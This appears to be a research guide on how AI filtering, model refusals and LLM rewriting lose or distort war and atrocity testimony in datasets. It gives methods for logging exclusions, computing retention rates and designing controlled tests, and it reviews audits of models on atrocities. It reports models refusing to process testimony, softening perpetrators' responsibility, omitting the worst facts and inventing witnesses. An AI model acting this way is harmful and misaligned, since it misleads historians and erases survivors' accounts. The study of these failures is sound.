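The judges looked for changes that no narrator's point of view could justify, including omitting the perpetrator of a harmful act and presenting a stated cause and its effect as merely one event after another. Both problems were six to seven times as common in stories as in summaries. When a change concerned the perpetrator and the judges could tell its direction, it reduced the perpetrator's responsibility in 67.4% of cases.

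One Italian news report says that a man persuaded his former partner to come to his home and allegedly raped her. The story based on it says that their conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". Every clause has a subject, but none identifies the man as the alleged attacker. An ordinary fact check would pass this sentence because it doesn't contradict the source. Of the 1,445 stories about harmful events, 562 did not contradict their source, but at least one judge found a distortion of responsibility in 34% of those 562.

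That 34% is uncertain because the judges often disagreed. Both judges found a distortion in only 27 of the 562 stories, or about 5%. When three of the researchers reviewed 50 disputed cases, they also disagreed, mostly about whether the narrator's viewpoint excused the change. The difference between stories and summaries is more reliable. Across the full set, both judges found a distortion of responsibility in 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries. Generating close summaries of testimony therefore carries less of this risk than generating stories from it.

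Even when the narrator was a "neutral observer", 35 of the 42 unjustified changes to the perpetrator's role reduced the perpetrator's responsibility, and 2 increased it. Only the stories told by bereaved relatives clearly increased responsibility more often than they reduced it, by 44 changes to 30.

Rewriting can also weaken a text as eyewitness evidence. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives, including oral histories but not war testimony. When the models were prompted to improve the stories, first-person pronouns fell by about 9%. Phrases such as "I saw" and "I walked" and words such as "because" became less common, while abstract nouns and hindsight became more common. A similar rewrite of war testimony might replace "I saw them take him" with a reflection on a tragic situation.

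Yet emotion words rose by 14% in the rewrites. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) likewise found that edits by language models increased negative emotional language by 24% to 38% and positive language by even more. A rewritten testimony may therefore sound more emotional than the original while containing less of what the witness saw, and a tool that measures only emotional tone would not detect the loss.

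Instructions reduce some of these changes. When van Nuenen asked the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, the average effect on style fell by 32%, and the decline in descriptions of actions and perceptions almost disappeared, but words that state causes still became less common. In an account of an atrocity, those words may connect an order to the deaths that followed.

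## Measuring and recording what was removed

Most losses cannot be detected from the finished dataset alone, so a project can measure them only by comparing the dataset with its source. Output quality is a poor substitute for this comparison, because in the firearm study by Zhu and colleagues it barely changed as the refusal rate varied.

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Give every source passage an identifier before processing starts, and log the identifier and the reason each time a passage drops out.
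2. Divide the source by event, place, period, speaker and type of source.
3. Compute each group's retention rate and compare the rates.
4. Read a random sample of the removed passages to estimate how many are false positives.
5. Compare the source itself with an independent list of events, to find gaps that existed before any filter ran.

From here on, the example is an invented collection of 10,000 passages about a wartime occupation. Of these, 6,000 come from administrative records, 2,000 from survivor testimony and 2,000 from soldiers' diaries.

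### Keeping a log of exclusions

The reason recorded in the log should identify the step that removed the passage and its settings, such as "toxicity classifier, version 2, score 0.83". A single "removed" code would group together losses that need different remedies. The project can rescan an illegible page, or try another model if the first refused to process a page, but nobody should restore a passage if the witness has withdrawn consent.

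Refusals are the hardest losses to record because they look like ordinary answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) collected 720 answers from three small models to questions about Americans and North Koreans with a history of mental illness. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. When the questions asked what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

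The researchers found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't". Their original search missed 20 refusals because Llama had used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 concerned North Koreans, so leaving them out would have lowered the ratio to 1.15.

Kashif and colleagues also recommend a third category, for answers that begin with a disclaimer. In the other half of their test, 28 of 160 answers about Americans opened with a reminder that the model was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans, so disclaimers and refusals mostly affected different groups. A translation with a warning attached is neither a clean success nor a loss, so a translation log could use the same three categories.

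### Dividing the source into groups

An archive's catalogue usually gives the period, place and type of source, but speakers can be harder to classify. *AboutMe* (2024) grouped websites by what their authors wrote about themselves on "about" pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier matched names to a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Name matching works for politicians and generals but would miss most villagers. For testimony, the interview's catalogue entry is a better guide to who is speaking.

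The kind of event matters most for accounts of atrocity, and a ready-made list exists. Wagner, Keydar and colleagues (2022), in *Topical Segmentation of Spoken Narratives*, worked with 1,000 Holocaust testimonies from the USC Shoah Foundation, an archive of recorded interviews. Most of the recordings came in one-minute segments with labels from the archive's own thesaurus. There were about 8,000 different labels, far too many for retention rates, since most groups would contain only a few passages. With the help of Holocaust scholars, the team reduced them to 29 topics. These five matter most here:

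| Topic | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Brutality | Physical or mental cruelty that someone inflicts on purpose |
| Hardship | Physical or mental suffering that comes from conditions |
| Deportations | Forced transport to a ghetto, a camp or any other unwanted destination |
| Extermination, execution, death march | Any violent, intended killing |
| Extreme | The killing of a child, suicide, or surviving a massacre |

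Because filters flag violent words, a dataset could keep accounts of deportation trains but lose accounts of the shootings at the end of the journey. Recording both under a single "persecution" category would hide this difference.

The list needs some changes before a project can use it to measure losses. Wagner and colleagues gave each segment one topic, and when in doubt, their annotators chose the one more specific to the Holocaust. A page about a beating on a deportation train concerns both brutality and deportation, so a retention count should allow several topics per passage. Sexual violence has no topic of its own, so its loss would be counted under brutality and not shown separately. A project on another war would also have to replace topics such as "Ghetto" and "Jewish life and faith".

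Automatic labelling is risky. The team's classifier chose the right topic for about 55% of segments, which is impressive with 29 options but too low for this purpose. If it labels many accounts of shootings as "Migration", the retention rates of the two topics will look more alike than they are. People also find the task difficult. When two trained annotators each divided and labelled the same seven testimonies, the average similarity between their lists of topics was only 0.4, where 1 would mean identical lists. The archive's existing labels are probably the best starting point. The project also needs to label the whole source before filtering, because otherwise it cannot count the removed passages by topic.

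### How a 14% loss can conceal a 95% loss

Suppose the filter removes 5% of the administrative records, 40% of the testimony and 15% of the diaries:

| Type of source | Before | Removed | After | Retention rate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative records | 6,000 | 300 | 5,700 | 95% | 60% | 66% |
| Survivor testimony | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 60% | 20% | 14% |
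| Soldiers' diaries | 2,000 | 300 | 1,700 | 85% | 20% | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,400 | 8,600 | 86% | 100% | 100% |

The overall loss of 14% is an average weighted by the size of each group:

0.6 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 14%

The administrative records largely determine the average because there are so many of them. If accounts of one massacre make up 1% of a collection, removing them all adds only one percentage point to the overall loss.

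A group's new share depends on how its retention rate compares with the overall rate:

new share = old share × (group's retention rate ÷ overall retention rate)

Testimony's share after filtering is 20% × (60 ÷ 86), or about 14%. The diaries lose 300 passages, which reduces their coverage, but they don't become under-represented. Their share hardly changes because their retention rate is close to the overall one.

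The figure for testimony is itself an average. Suppose the survivors' passages divide by topic like this, with each passage counted once to keep the sums simple:

| Topic | Before | Removed | After | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extermination, execution, death march | 200 | 190 | 10 | 5% |
| Brutality | 300 | 240 | 60 | 20% |
| Deportations | 200 | 110 | 90 | 45% |
| All other topics | 1,300 | 260 | 1,040 | 80% |

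The dataset now has ten passages in which survivors describe killings. The project could divide these by village and month, but the removal rates become less reliable as the groups shrink. If a village has four passages and the filter removes two, the 50% loss may be due to chance. A project should therefore give the counts next to the rates.

Two ratios are useful for comparing groups. The *retention ratio* divides one group's retention rate by another's, which here gives 0.63 for testimony against administrative records (60% ÷ 95%). The *removal ratio* divides the removal rates instead, which gives 8 (40% ÷ 5%).

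The removal ratio and the retention ratio can give very different impressions, as the experiment by Stranisci and Hardmeier shows. The C4 word list caused losses of 4.2% for Western women and 2.3% for Western men. Its removal ratio is 1.8, a marked difference in treatment, but its retention ratio is 0.98, so the balance between the groups hardly changes. One of the quality filters removed 33.1% of the sentences about Western women and 44.6% of those about Western men. Its removal ratio of 0.74 is closer to 1, but its retention ratio is 1.21, so it shifts the balance much more, in the women's favour. The removal ratio is better for judging how selective a filter is, and the retention ratio is better for judging how the filter changes the balance of the dataset.

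Both ratios also depend on the cut-off score. *AboutMe* examined whose pages remain if a developer keeps only the top-scoring tenth, and whose disappear if the developer removes only the bottom tenth. A project that has saved its classifier's scores can compute retention rates at several cut-offs before choosing one.

### Why the lost passages are not missing at random

Researchers often drop missing items and analyse the rest. This is fairly safe when the loss is unrelated to content, as when a damaged disk destroys every hundredth file. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) took this approach with yes-or-no judgements from 19 models. Three gave no usable answer for 70% to 82% of the texts, probably because they struggled with the required format. The paper notes that dropping these cases creates no directional bias unless refusals are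 correlated with the judgement. A filter that removes passages because they describe killing does not meet this condition, since the loss depends on content.

Statisticians call data *missing at random* if the chance of losing an item depends only on facts that are still on record, such as the type of source. They usually correct for such losses by giving the remaining items more weight. In the example, counting each surviving testimony passage 1.67 times would bring testimony back to 20% of the total. But the ten passages on killing would then count as about 17, compared with 200 in the source. Weighting by topic as well would count each of the ten 20 times, but this wouldn't recover what the other 190 witnesses described. Adding paraphrases of accepted passages wouldn't recover it either. The ten may also be unusually mild, since the filter let them through.

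Kashif and colleagues tested whether seven automatic tools for detecting bias in text, including word lists and language models, could detect this kind of loss when given the refusals too. Without the refusals, one word list scored the answers about North Koreans as 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. Including them lowered the ratio to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains no insults. The group that the model refused to answer about more often therefore appeared to be treated better. None of the seven tools detected the gap in refusals, although counting them by nationality made it obvious. All the refusals came from one model and none concerned war, but the same problem would affect any tool that scores one answer at a time.

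### Estimating how many removals were mistakes

A low retention rate for testimony doesn't prove that the filter is making mistakes, because the project's rule may exclude much of it. To find out, someone has to read removed passages and compare them with the rule.

Suppose a historian reads 200 of the 1,400 removed passages, chosen at random, and finds that the rule would have kept 120. That is 60%, so the best estimate of all false positives is 840. Another sample would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson score interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the likely range:

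(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the proportion of false positives in the sample (0.6), n is the sample size (200) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 53% to 67%, or about 740 to 940 of the 1,400 removals. With 30 false positives in a sample of 50, the range would be about 650 to 1,030.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for a historian misreading the rule or applying it more strictly late in the day. A second person should judge some of the same passages independently, and the project should publish how often the two agreed.

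A random sample of 200 would contain about 114 passages of testimony, 43 from diaries and 43 from administrative records. Suppose 84, 22 and 14 of these, respectively, are false positives. Scaling up these counts suggests that the filter wrongly removed about 590 passages of testimony, 150 from diaries and 100 from administrative records. Restoring them all would raise the retention rate for testimony from 60% to about 89%, and its share of the dataset from 14% to 19%. This would mean that the filter's mistakes caused most of the imbalance, and the rule caused the small remainder.

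The estimates for the smaller groups are rough. If 14 of the 43 administrative records sampled were false positives, the whole group could plausibly contain about 60 to 140. If the main purpose is to compare groups, it's better to read the same number of passages from each and then weight the results by group size to estimate the total. To identify the false positives among the 1,200 passages that nobody read, the project would have to read those too, or correct the filter and run it again.

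### Gaps that were already in the sources

A dataset can be very uneven even if a project removes nothing, because some wars leave far more text than others. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, measured this for 22 countries between January 2020 and February 2026. The study divided the number of English-language news articles about each country's conflicts by the number of violent events and protests there. The articles came from GDELT, a database of world news, and the events from ACLED, which records political violence worldwide.

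| Country | Articles per event |
|---|---|
| Myanmar | 0.29 |
| South Sudan | 1.02 |
| Ukraine | 4.21 |
| Lebanon | 6.51 |
| Iran | 12.12 |
| Israel | 63.9 |

Nemkova reports a 224-fold difference between Myanmar and Israel in the number of articles per event. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, about 1.1 million, but also the most events, so its ratio is moderate. Six of the seven countries with the lowest ratios are in sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia, and the other is Yemen.

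The measure is crude because it counts articles regardless of length or depth and largely omits reporting in local languages such as Burmese and Hausa. A dataset builder who collects in those languages might find a much smaller gap. But ACLED also misses events where journalists have little access, so the ratios may understate the neglect of some wars.

Nemkova also asked two models whether deaths in a given country would rise sharply over a 30-day period. Given only the country's name and the dates, Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no rises in the 120 cases from the four most-covered countries, so it missed all five that occurred. Nemkova attributes this to uneven training data, but had no access to that data and acknowledges that the study cannot establish the cause. Filtering, later training or the lack of detail in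 the prompt might also have contributed.

In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) found distortions in how language models classify violence in West Africa that uneven news coverage cannot easily explain. They took 1,000 ACLED events each from Nigeria and Cameroon, half involving state forces and half other armed groups. Six models sorted short descriptions of the events into six types, including battles and violence against civilians. In Cameroon, Gemma 3 4B labelled 62 of 339 battles as violence against civilians, but labelled none of the 362 attacks on civilians as battles.

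The models also labelled events differently when state forces were involved. In Nigeria, Llama 3.2 3B was 36 percentage points less likely to label such events as violence against civilians. Much of this gap, which Muki and Owolabi interpret as bias, may reflect real differences between the events. A model they trained on ACLED data classified 97% of the Nigerian events correctly and still showed a gap of 31 points, which suggests that the sampled events involving state forces were less often attacks on civilians. The error rates are better evidence of bias. Mistral 7B correctly identified attacks on civilians 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces had carried them out.

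These errors occurred after the sources were chosen, and they did not involve removing any passages. A project that used such a model to sort its source by type of event would mislabel some state attacks, which would make its retention rates inaccurate. It should check a sample of the labels separately for each side in the war.

To separate source gaps from filtering, a project needs an outside list of events, such as a register of killings compiled by a court or a human rights group. Suppose such a register lists 25 killings in each of two districts in the invented collection. The source has 300 passages of testimony about the killings and their aftermath in the northern district, and 30 from the southern one. If the filter keeps 60% of each, 180 and 18 remain. The north had ten times as much text before filtering and has ten times as much afterwards, so the filter did not cause the gap.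 If the filter instead keeps only 30% of the southern passages, 9 remain and the gap is twentyfold:

final gap = source gap × retention ratio = 10 × (60 ÷ 30) = 20

The remedies differ. A better filter could remove the second factor, but only more interviews or other archives could reduce the first.

### What a dataset's record should state

This information usually goes in a datasheet, a document that describes a dataset's contents, purpose, collection and recommended uses. Ciston recommends datasheets to help people choose the right dataset for a task. But Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent model developers follow the format of such templates while describing their filters only vaguely. The report on Google's Gemma, for instance, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without further detail.

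For the invented collection, a useful record could fit on one page:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source before filtering | 10,000 passages: 6,000 administrative, 2,000 testimony, 2,000 diaries |
| Rule and tool | Text of the rule; classifier, version, cut-off score and date of the run |
| Overall loss | 1,400 passages (14%), with refusals and provider blocks counted separately |
| Retention by type of source | 95%, 60% and 85% |
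| Lowest retention by topic | Survivors' accounts of killings: 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Mistaken removals | 120 of 200 sampled; about 740 to 930 in total |
| Gaps in the source | Ten times as much testimony from the north as from the south, for the same number of listed killings |
| Removed passages | Where they are, and who may read them |

The last entry lets another team check the count or apply a different rule. C4's developers went further and released both filtered and unfiltered versions. The archive may have to keep removed testimony under its own access rules. A very small count, such as "one passage from one survivor in this village", may identify the witness, so the project can publish a combined figure for several villages and keep the detailed one private.

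Nemkova wants developers of large models to publish similar figures for each conflict zone, including its share of the training data and how that share relates to the model's performance. The proposal would require them to disclose differences in coverage, but not to equalise it.

### What the European template asks

The European Union's transparency rule for general-purpose models requires much less. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has one field on removed material, "Removal of illegal content". In it, the provider describes in general terms the measures, such as keywords, lists of blocked sites or classifiers, that it took to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law. The template's examples of such content are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyrighted works.

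The disclosure requirement does not cover how much the provider removed, from which groups, or how often the filter was wrong. It also excludes data selection, such as choosing text to make the model more capable. A survivor's account of a massacre is not normally illegal, so a provider that removes it for being graphic has no clear duty to disclose the removal. If a filter for terrorist content removed the account by mistake, the provider would have to describe the filter but would not have to report the mistake.

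Other parts of the template reveal little about losses. The section on size covers the data after pre-processing, and its middle option for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A provider could filter out half of a 9-trillion-token corpus and still tick the same box. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must describe in general terms how it selected that part, which might reveal some filtering. In the section on synthetic data, providers must list the models that generated text for training, but not what those models refused to process. That section also excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, so a provider need not report there that a model labelled its testimonies.

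A provider could publish retention rates in the summary's optional field for other information about data processing that is relevant to people's rights under EU law. The European Commission says the summaries should help researchers assess a model's limitations and help other companies judge the diversity of its training data, and retention rates would help with both.

The template dates from July 2025, and the European Commission still offers that version on its website. The Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also lists the template among its current documents. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

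In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026. Many major providers had released updated models by then, but none had published a summary for them.

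## Testing what the trained model lost

Retention rates measure how much of a dataset remains after filtering. The model trained on it may lose more or less than they suggest, so finding out what it lost requires testing it. A model may still learn the main facts of a massacre from an encyclopedia article after a filter removes every survivor's account. But a small model may learn very little from three pages of testimony, even if the filter removes nothing.

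Researchers have tested what filtering removes from a model's knowledge in two ways. In an experiment, they train models with and without the filtered text, so they can attribute differences between the models to the filter. In an audit, they question a finished model without knowing what its developer removed, so they can't tell whether filtering caused the gaps they find. The main experiments cover toxic text, medicine and biology, and only the audits cover atrocities, so the effect of removing accounts of war is still unknown.

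### Filtering out toxic text

The most extensive early experiment dates from 2023. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, researchers trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, far smaller than today's leading models. To test toxicity filters, they took a version of C4 without its word list filter, scored every document with Perspective, and removed those above one of five cut-offs. The last three columns show the change from a model trained on all the data:

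| Cut-off score | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest cut-off halved toxic output, which favours filtering. The other two columns, recognition and question answering, count against it. Filtered models still scored lower on both after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same examples. Recognition fell most on hateful statements written to fool classifiers, from 84.2 to 75.6 in the hardest set. A model with this weakness might also be worse at telling a propaganda leaflet from a historian's quotation of it, though the experiment did not test that.

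The losses in question answering are harder to interpret because the filter removed 39% of the data at a cut-off of 0.3. The researchers acknowledge that the smaller amount of text may explain the lower scores, and they had no control model trained on data with the same amount of text removed at random.

Another of their results suggests that the amount of data removed is not the whole explanation. When they removed the 8% of the data with the lowest toxicity scores, question answering improved by 1.7% and recognition by 1.4%, but toxic output rose by 15.6%. Removing the most toxic 5% had slightly lowered the question-answering score. However, the researchers could not afford to repeat their training runs, so differences of one or two per cent may be due to chance.

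The choice of filter also mattered. The C4 word list removed 21% of the data and reduced toxic output by 26%, while Perspective removed only 14% and reduced it by 24%.

The same researchers also removed whole types of source from the Pile, a training collection with 22 components. Its books scored high for quality but contained far more profanity and toxicity than the rest. Removing the books, 7% of the data, lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average. Removing medical papers, 15% of the data, lowered the average by only 1.2%, but scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8%. An average score can therefore hide damage to one subject, much as an overall retention rate can. The result for books also suggests a risk for memoirs, which a toxicity filter may remove even though they are valuable training text.

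### Adding toxic text on purpose

The best pretraining data can depend on what developers do to a model after pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on C4 and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. They raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice.

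They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity away from patterns associated with toxicity while it writes. The scores below run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic text:

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
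| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the one trained without it, as advocates of filtering would expect, but it was less toxic after every treatment. This advantage was greatest when 4chan made up roughly 10% to 15% of the data and shrank at higher shares.

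Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few examples of toxicity stores the concept in a pattern that overlaps with unrelated ones, so suppressing it disrupts other abilities. They suggest that more examples make the concept easier to separate, and they tested this by training simple classifiers to detect toxic statements from the models' internal activity. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average when 25% of the model's training data came from 4chan.

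The comparison under strong steering makes the 4chan model look better than it should, because steering damaged its general ability to predict text more than it damaged the other model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the C4 model. Compared at those settings, the 4chan model was still much less toxic on the test in the table (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on a second test (14.3 against 13.3). The models with 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion.

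These results weaken the argument that removing hateful text necessarily makes the finished model safer. They are most relevant to propaganda and perpetrators' boasts, which endorse violence as many 4chan posts do. They have little bearing on survivors' accounts, and the experiment did not test whether the models knew more history.

### Filtering out a whole topic

Filtering out accounts of atrocities removes a subject from the training data as well as a tone. The closest experiments removed medicine or biology. They tested whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so the loss of knowledge that counts as a success in these studies would be a failure for a historian.

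In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. One filter removed whole documents, while another removed only the medical words and phrases.

The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. With the finer filter, their answers to common health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct. Scores on biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects did not drop noticeably.

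The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model. With the finer filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With the document filter, the fraction was about 1/30. Using a larger model may therefore not make up for missing accounts of an event, and may even widen the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

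The finer filter is better for a developer who wants to lose as little harmless text as possible. In testimony, it would keep a witness's account of her wedding but remove her account of a shooting, even if both were in the same paragraph.

*Deep Ignorance* provides stronger evidence that a developer can remove a topic without harming a model's knowledge of other topics. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens each. The stricter of two filters removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one. They saw no decline in scores on a test covering 53 subjects outside biology.

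That result favours filtering, but a broad test can miss narrow losses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 44% of the documents flagged by the *Deep Ignorance* classifier were hazardous. If a filter wrongly removes the only ten documents about a minor event, a broad test will almost never include a question about that event.

Shilov and colleagues separately measured the effects of filtering on the removed topic, related topics and everything else. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. A narrow filter removed only biology articles, and a broad one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then trained the filtered models on biology until they caught up with an unfiltered model. This took 85 million tokens after the narrow filter and 92 million after the broad one, which suggests that the narrowly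 filtered model had learned a little biology from the related articles. A model may similarly learn something about killings from articles on deportations and war crimes trials.

In another experiment, the team tried to keep a small model from learning Spanish while training it on children's stories in English and Spanish. The filter's effect weakened quickly when even a small share of the Spanish text got through. An imperfect filter might therefore do limited damage to a model's knowledge of Auschwitz, which thousands of texts describe, but erase its knowledge of a village massacre described in only four.

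The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they could still use information they hadn't learned in training. A search tool that supplies testimony might therefore make up for some of what a filtered history model lacks, provided the model doesn't refuse to process it.

Rathi and Radford also found that models without medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. In earlier studies of toxicity filtering, however, models that had seen little toxic text were harder to train to respond to it properly. Results from filtering toxic text may therefore not apply to filters that remove a subject.

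None of these experiments used a war corpus. It is unclear whether anyone has trained separate models on a war corpus with and without its atrocity passages.

### What audits find about atrocities

For *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) asked Bing Chat, Bard and ChatGPT 74 questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. They compared the 666 answers with a baseline from Western and Ukrainian historians. The answers date from September 2023, so the error rates do not describe current systems.

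Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on claims that deniers make about four atrocities. One asks whether the peasants' greed caused the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–1933 in Soviet Ukraine. Experts wrote nine yes-or-no questions about each atrocity, and the team asked them in English and one other language. The models gave 37 wrong answers out of 370:

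| Atrocity | Wrong in English | Wrong in the second language |
|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | 1 of 45 | 1 of 45 (Ukrainian) |
| Holocaust | 2 of 45 | 3 of 45 (German) |
| Genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda | 5 of 45 | 5 of 45 (French) |
| Cambodian genocide | 2 of 45 | 18 of 55 (Khmer) |

The overall error rate of 10% is less impressive than it looks, because the right answer to about three-quarters of the questions was "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have been wrong only about 25% of the time. Some of the errors are also debatable. In German, Gemini agreed that the estimate of 80,000 deaths at the Majdanek camp was exaggerated, but explained that the exact figure was 78,000. Most of the errors on Rwanda came from one question about whether a court had convicted an organiser of conspiracy to commit genocide. The court had convicted him of genocide but not of conspiracy.

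The answer key appears to contain a mistake. It gives "no" as the answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, although the paper notes that a tribunal found that they did.

The Ukrainian audit found more errors, partly because its questions were more specific. Even in the best combination of system and language, only about half of the answers fully matched the baseline. Bard and ChatGPT answered about 70% of general questions about the Holocaust correctly in English. The systems usually gave correct answers about Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where German forces shot about 33,000 Jews in September 1941. They made more mistakes about less famous events, such as the pogrom in Lviv that year.

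Answers about atrocities against Ukrainians were the least accurate overall, and none of ChatGPT's Ukrainian-language answers on this topic was fully correct. More than half of Bard's answers across all topics included invented details, and some quoted witnesses who never existed. Makhortykh and colleagues asked each question only once per system and language, so some of the differences may be random.

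The third audit, *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), also measured omission. It introduced HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 contested events, not all of them violent, from 45 countries and regions. The dataset pairs a factual account of each event with a documented revisionist one. Five small or medium-sized models responded to 11 kinds of request about each event, such as a fact check, a museum label or a social media post. Three other models judged whether each response was closer to the factual account.

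The failure rate ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral 7B. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of these failures endorsed the revisionist account outright. In three of the models, about half of the failures omitted or softened the worst facts, for example by calling a state-made famine "agricultural difficulties". When prompts explicitly asked for the revisionist version, failure rates rose to between 81% and 97%.

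The rate was 11.4% for events in Germany, 12.2% for Russia and 22.7% for the United Kingdom. Iran had the highest rate, but that rate is based on a single event. Comparisons between smaller countries are unreliable because seven countries supply 84% of the events.

No historians helped build the dataset. When five people rated a sample of 30 responses, the judging models' verdicts matched the majority's about 86% of the time. This agreement reasonably supports the ranking of the models, but 30 responses is a small sample for such a varied set of events.

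### Why the audits do not show that filtering caused the errors

In all three audits, a model's accuracy varied by event or country. Filtering could cause this, but so could several other factors that an audit cannot rule out.

Even without a filter, a model would have little to learn from about some events because few sources cover them. For example, some wars receive few news articles per violent event.

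Language is another possible cause. The models made far more errors when asked the same questions about Cambodia in Khmer than in English. If filters had removed most accounts of the genocide, the English answers should have been poor as well. Ulloa and colleagues cite an estimate that Khmer makes up 0.12% of web content, compared with 20% for English. One model, Mixtral, answered a Khmer question about responsibility for the genocide with "Angkor Wat", so it evidently struggled with the language. But scarcity on the web doesn't explain everything, since Ukrainian makes up only 0.44% of web content and the models made a single error in it.

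The errors may even come from too little filtering. Several of the wrong Khmer answers blamed Vietnam for the genocide or portrayed the Khmer Rouge as patriots, which suggests that the models had learned from nationalist or revisionist texts.

Training after pretraining also affects what a model will write. Makhortykh and colleagues attribute some of Bard's missing answers to its safeguards. More than half of ChatGPT's English and Russian answers contained moral judgements, such as calling an event a "dark chapter", and the researchers think safety training is one likely source. A model that doesn't answer a question, or that adds condemnation to its answer, may still have learned the facts.

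Finally, errors depend on the kind of text requested. In HistoricalMisinfo, social media posts, museum labels and speeches had the highest failure rates, while fact checks and textbook passages had some of the lowest. If a model includes the death toll in a fact check but omits it from a museum label, missing training data cannot be the reason. The prompts may also be at fault. One prompt was for a museum label about a "significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957, meaning the explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym. The prompt did not include the accident's name, and a model wrote about a burst dam.

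An audit could narrow down the causes of a model's failures by asking each question in several languages and formats, then repeating it with a relevant passage in the prompt. If the model still fails with the passage, missing knowledge is not the only problem. With a fully open model such as Olmo, researchers could also search the training data for the event. But to isolate the filter's effect, they have to train models themselves.

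### Designing a controlled test

A sound test needs several versions of one dataset that differ only in what the team removed. In the invented collection of 10,000 passages, the filter removed 1,400, mostly testimony. If the team compared only the models trained on the filtered and full datasets, it could not tell whether any decline in performance came from losing accounts of atrocities or from having less text.

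Random removal provides a control. Removing any 1,400 passages at random would take about 840 administrative records but only 280 passages of testimony, so the control would also differ in its mix of sources. A better control removes the same number from each type of source:

| Version of the dataset | Records removed | Testimony removed | Diaries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered | 300 | 800 | 300 |
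| Random | about 840 | about 280 | about 280 |
| Random within each type | 300 | 800 | 300 |

The last version omits as much testimony as the filtered one, but the passages are removed without regard to content. Comparing the two isolates the effect of removing passages about atrocities specifically. The team should remove the same number of tokens, as well as passages, from both versions, because filters often remove longer texts. It should also train every model on the same total number of tokens by repeating some of the remaining text, as *Deep Ignorance* did.

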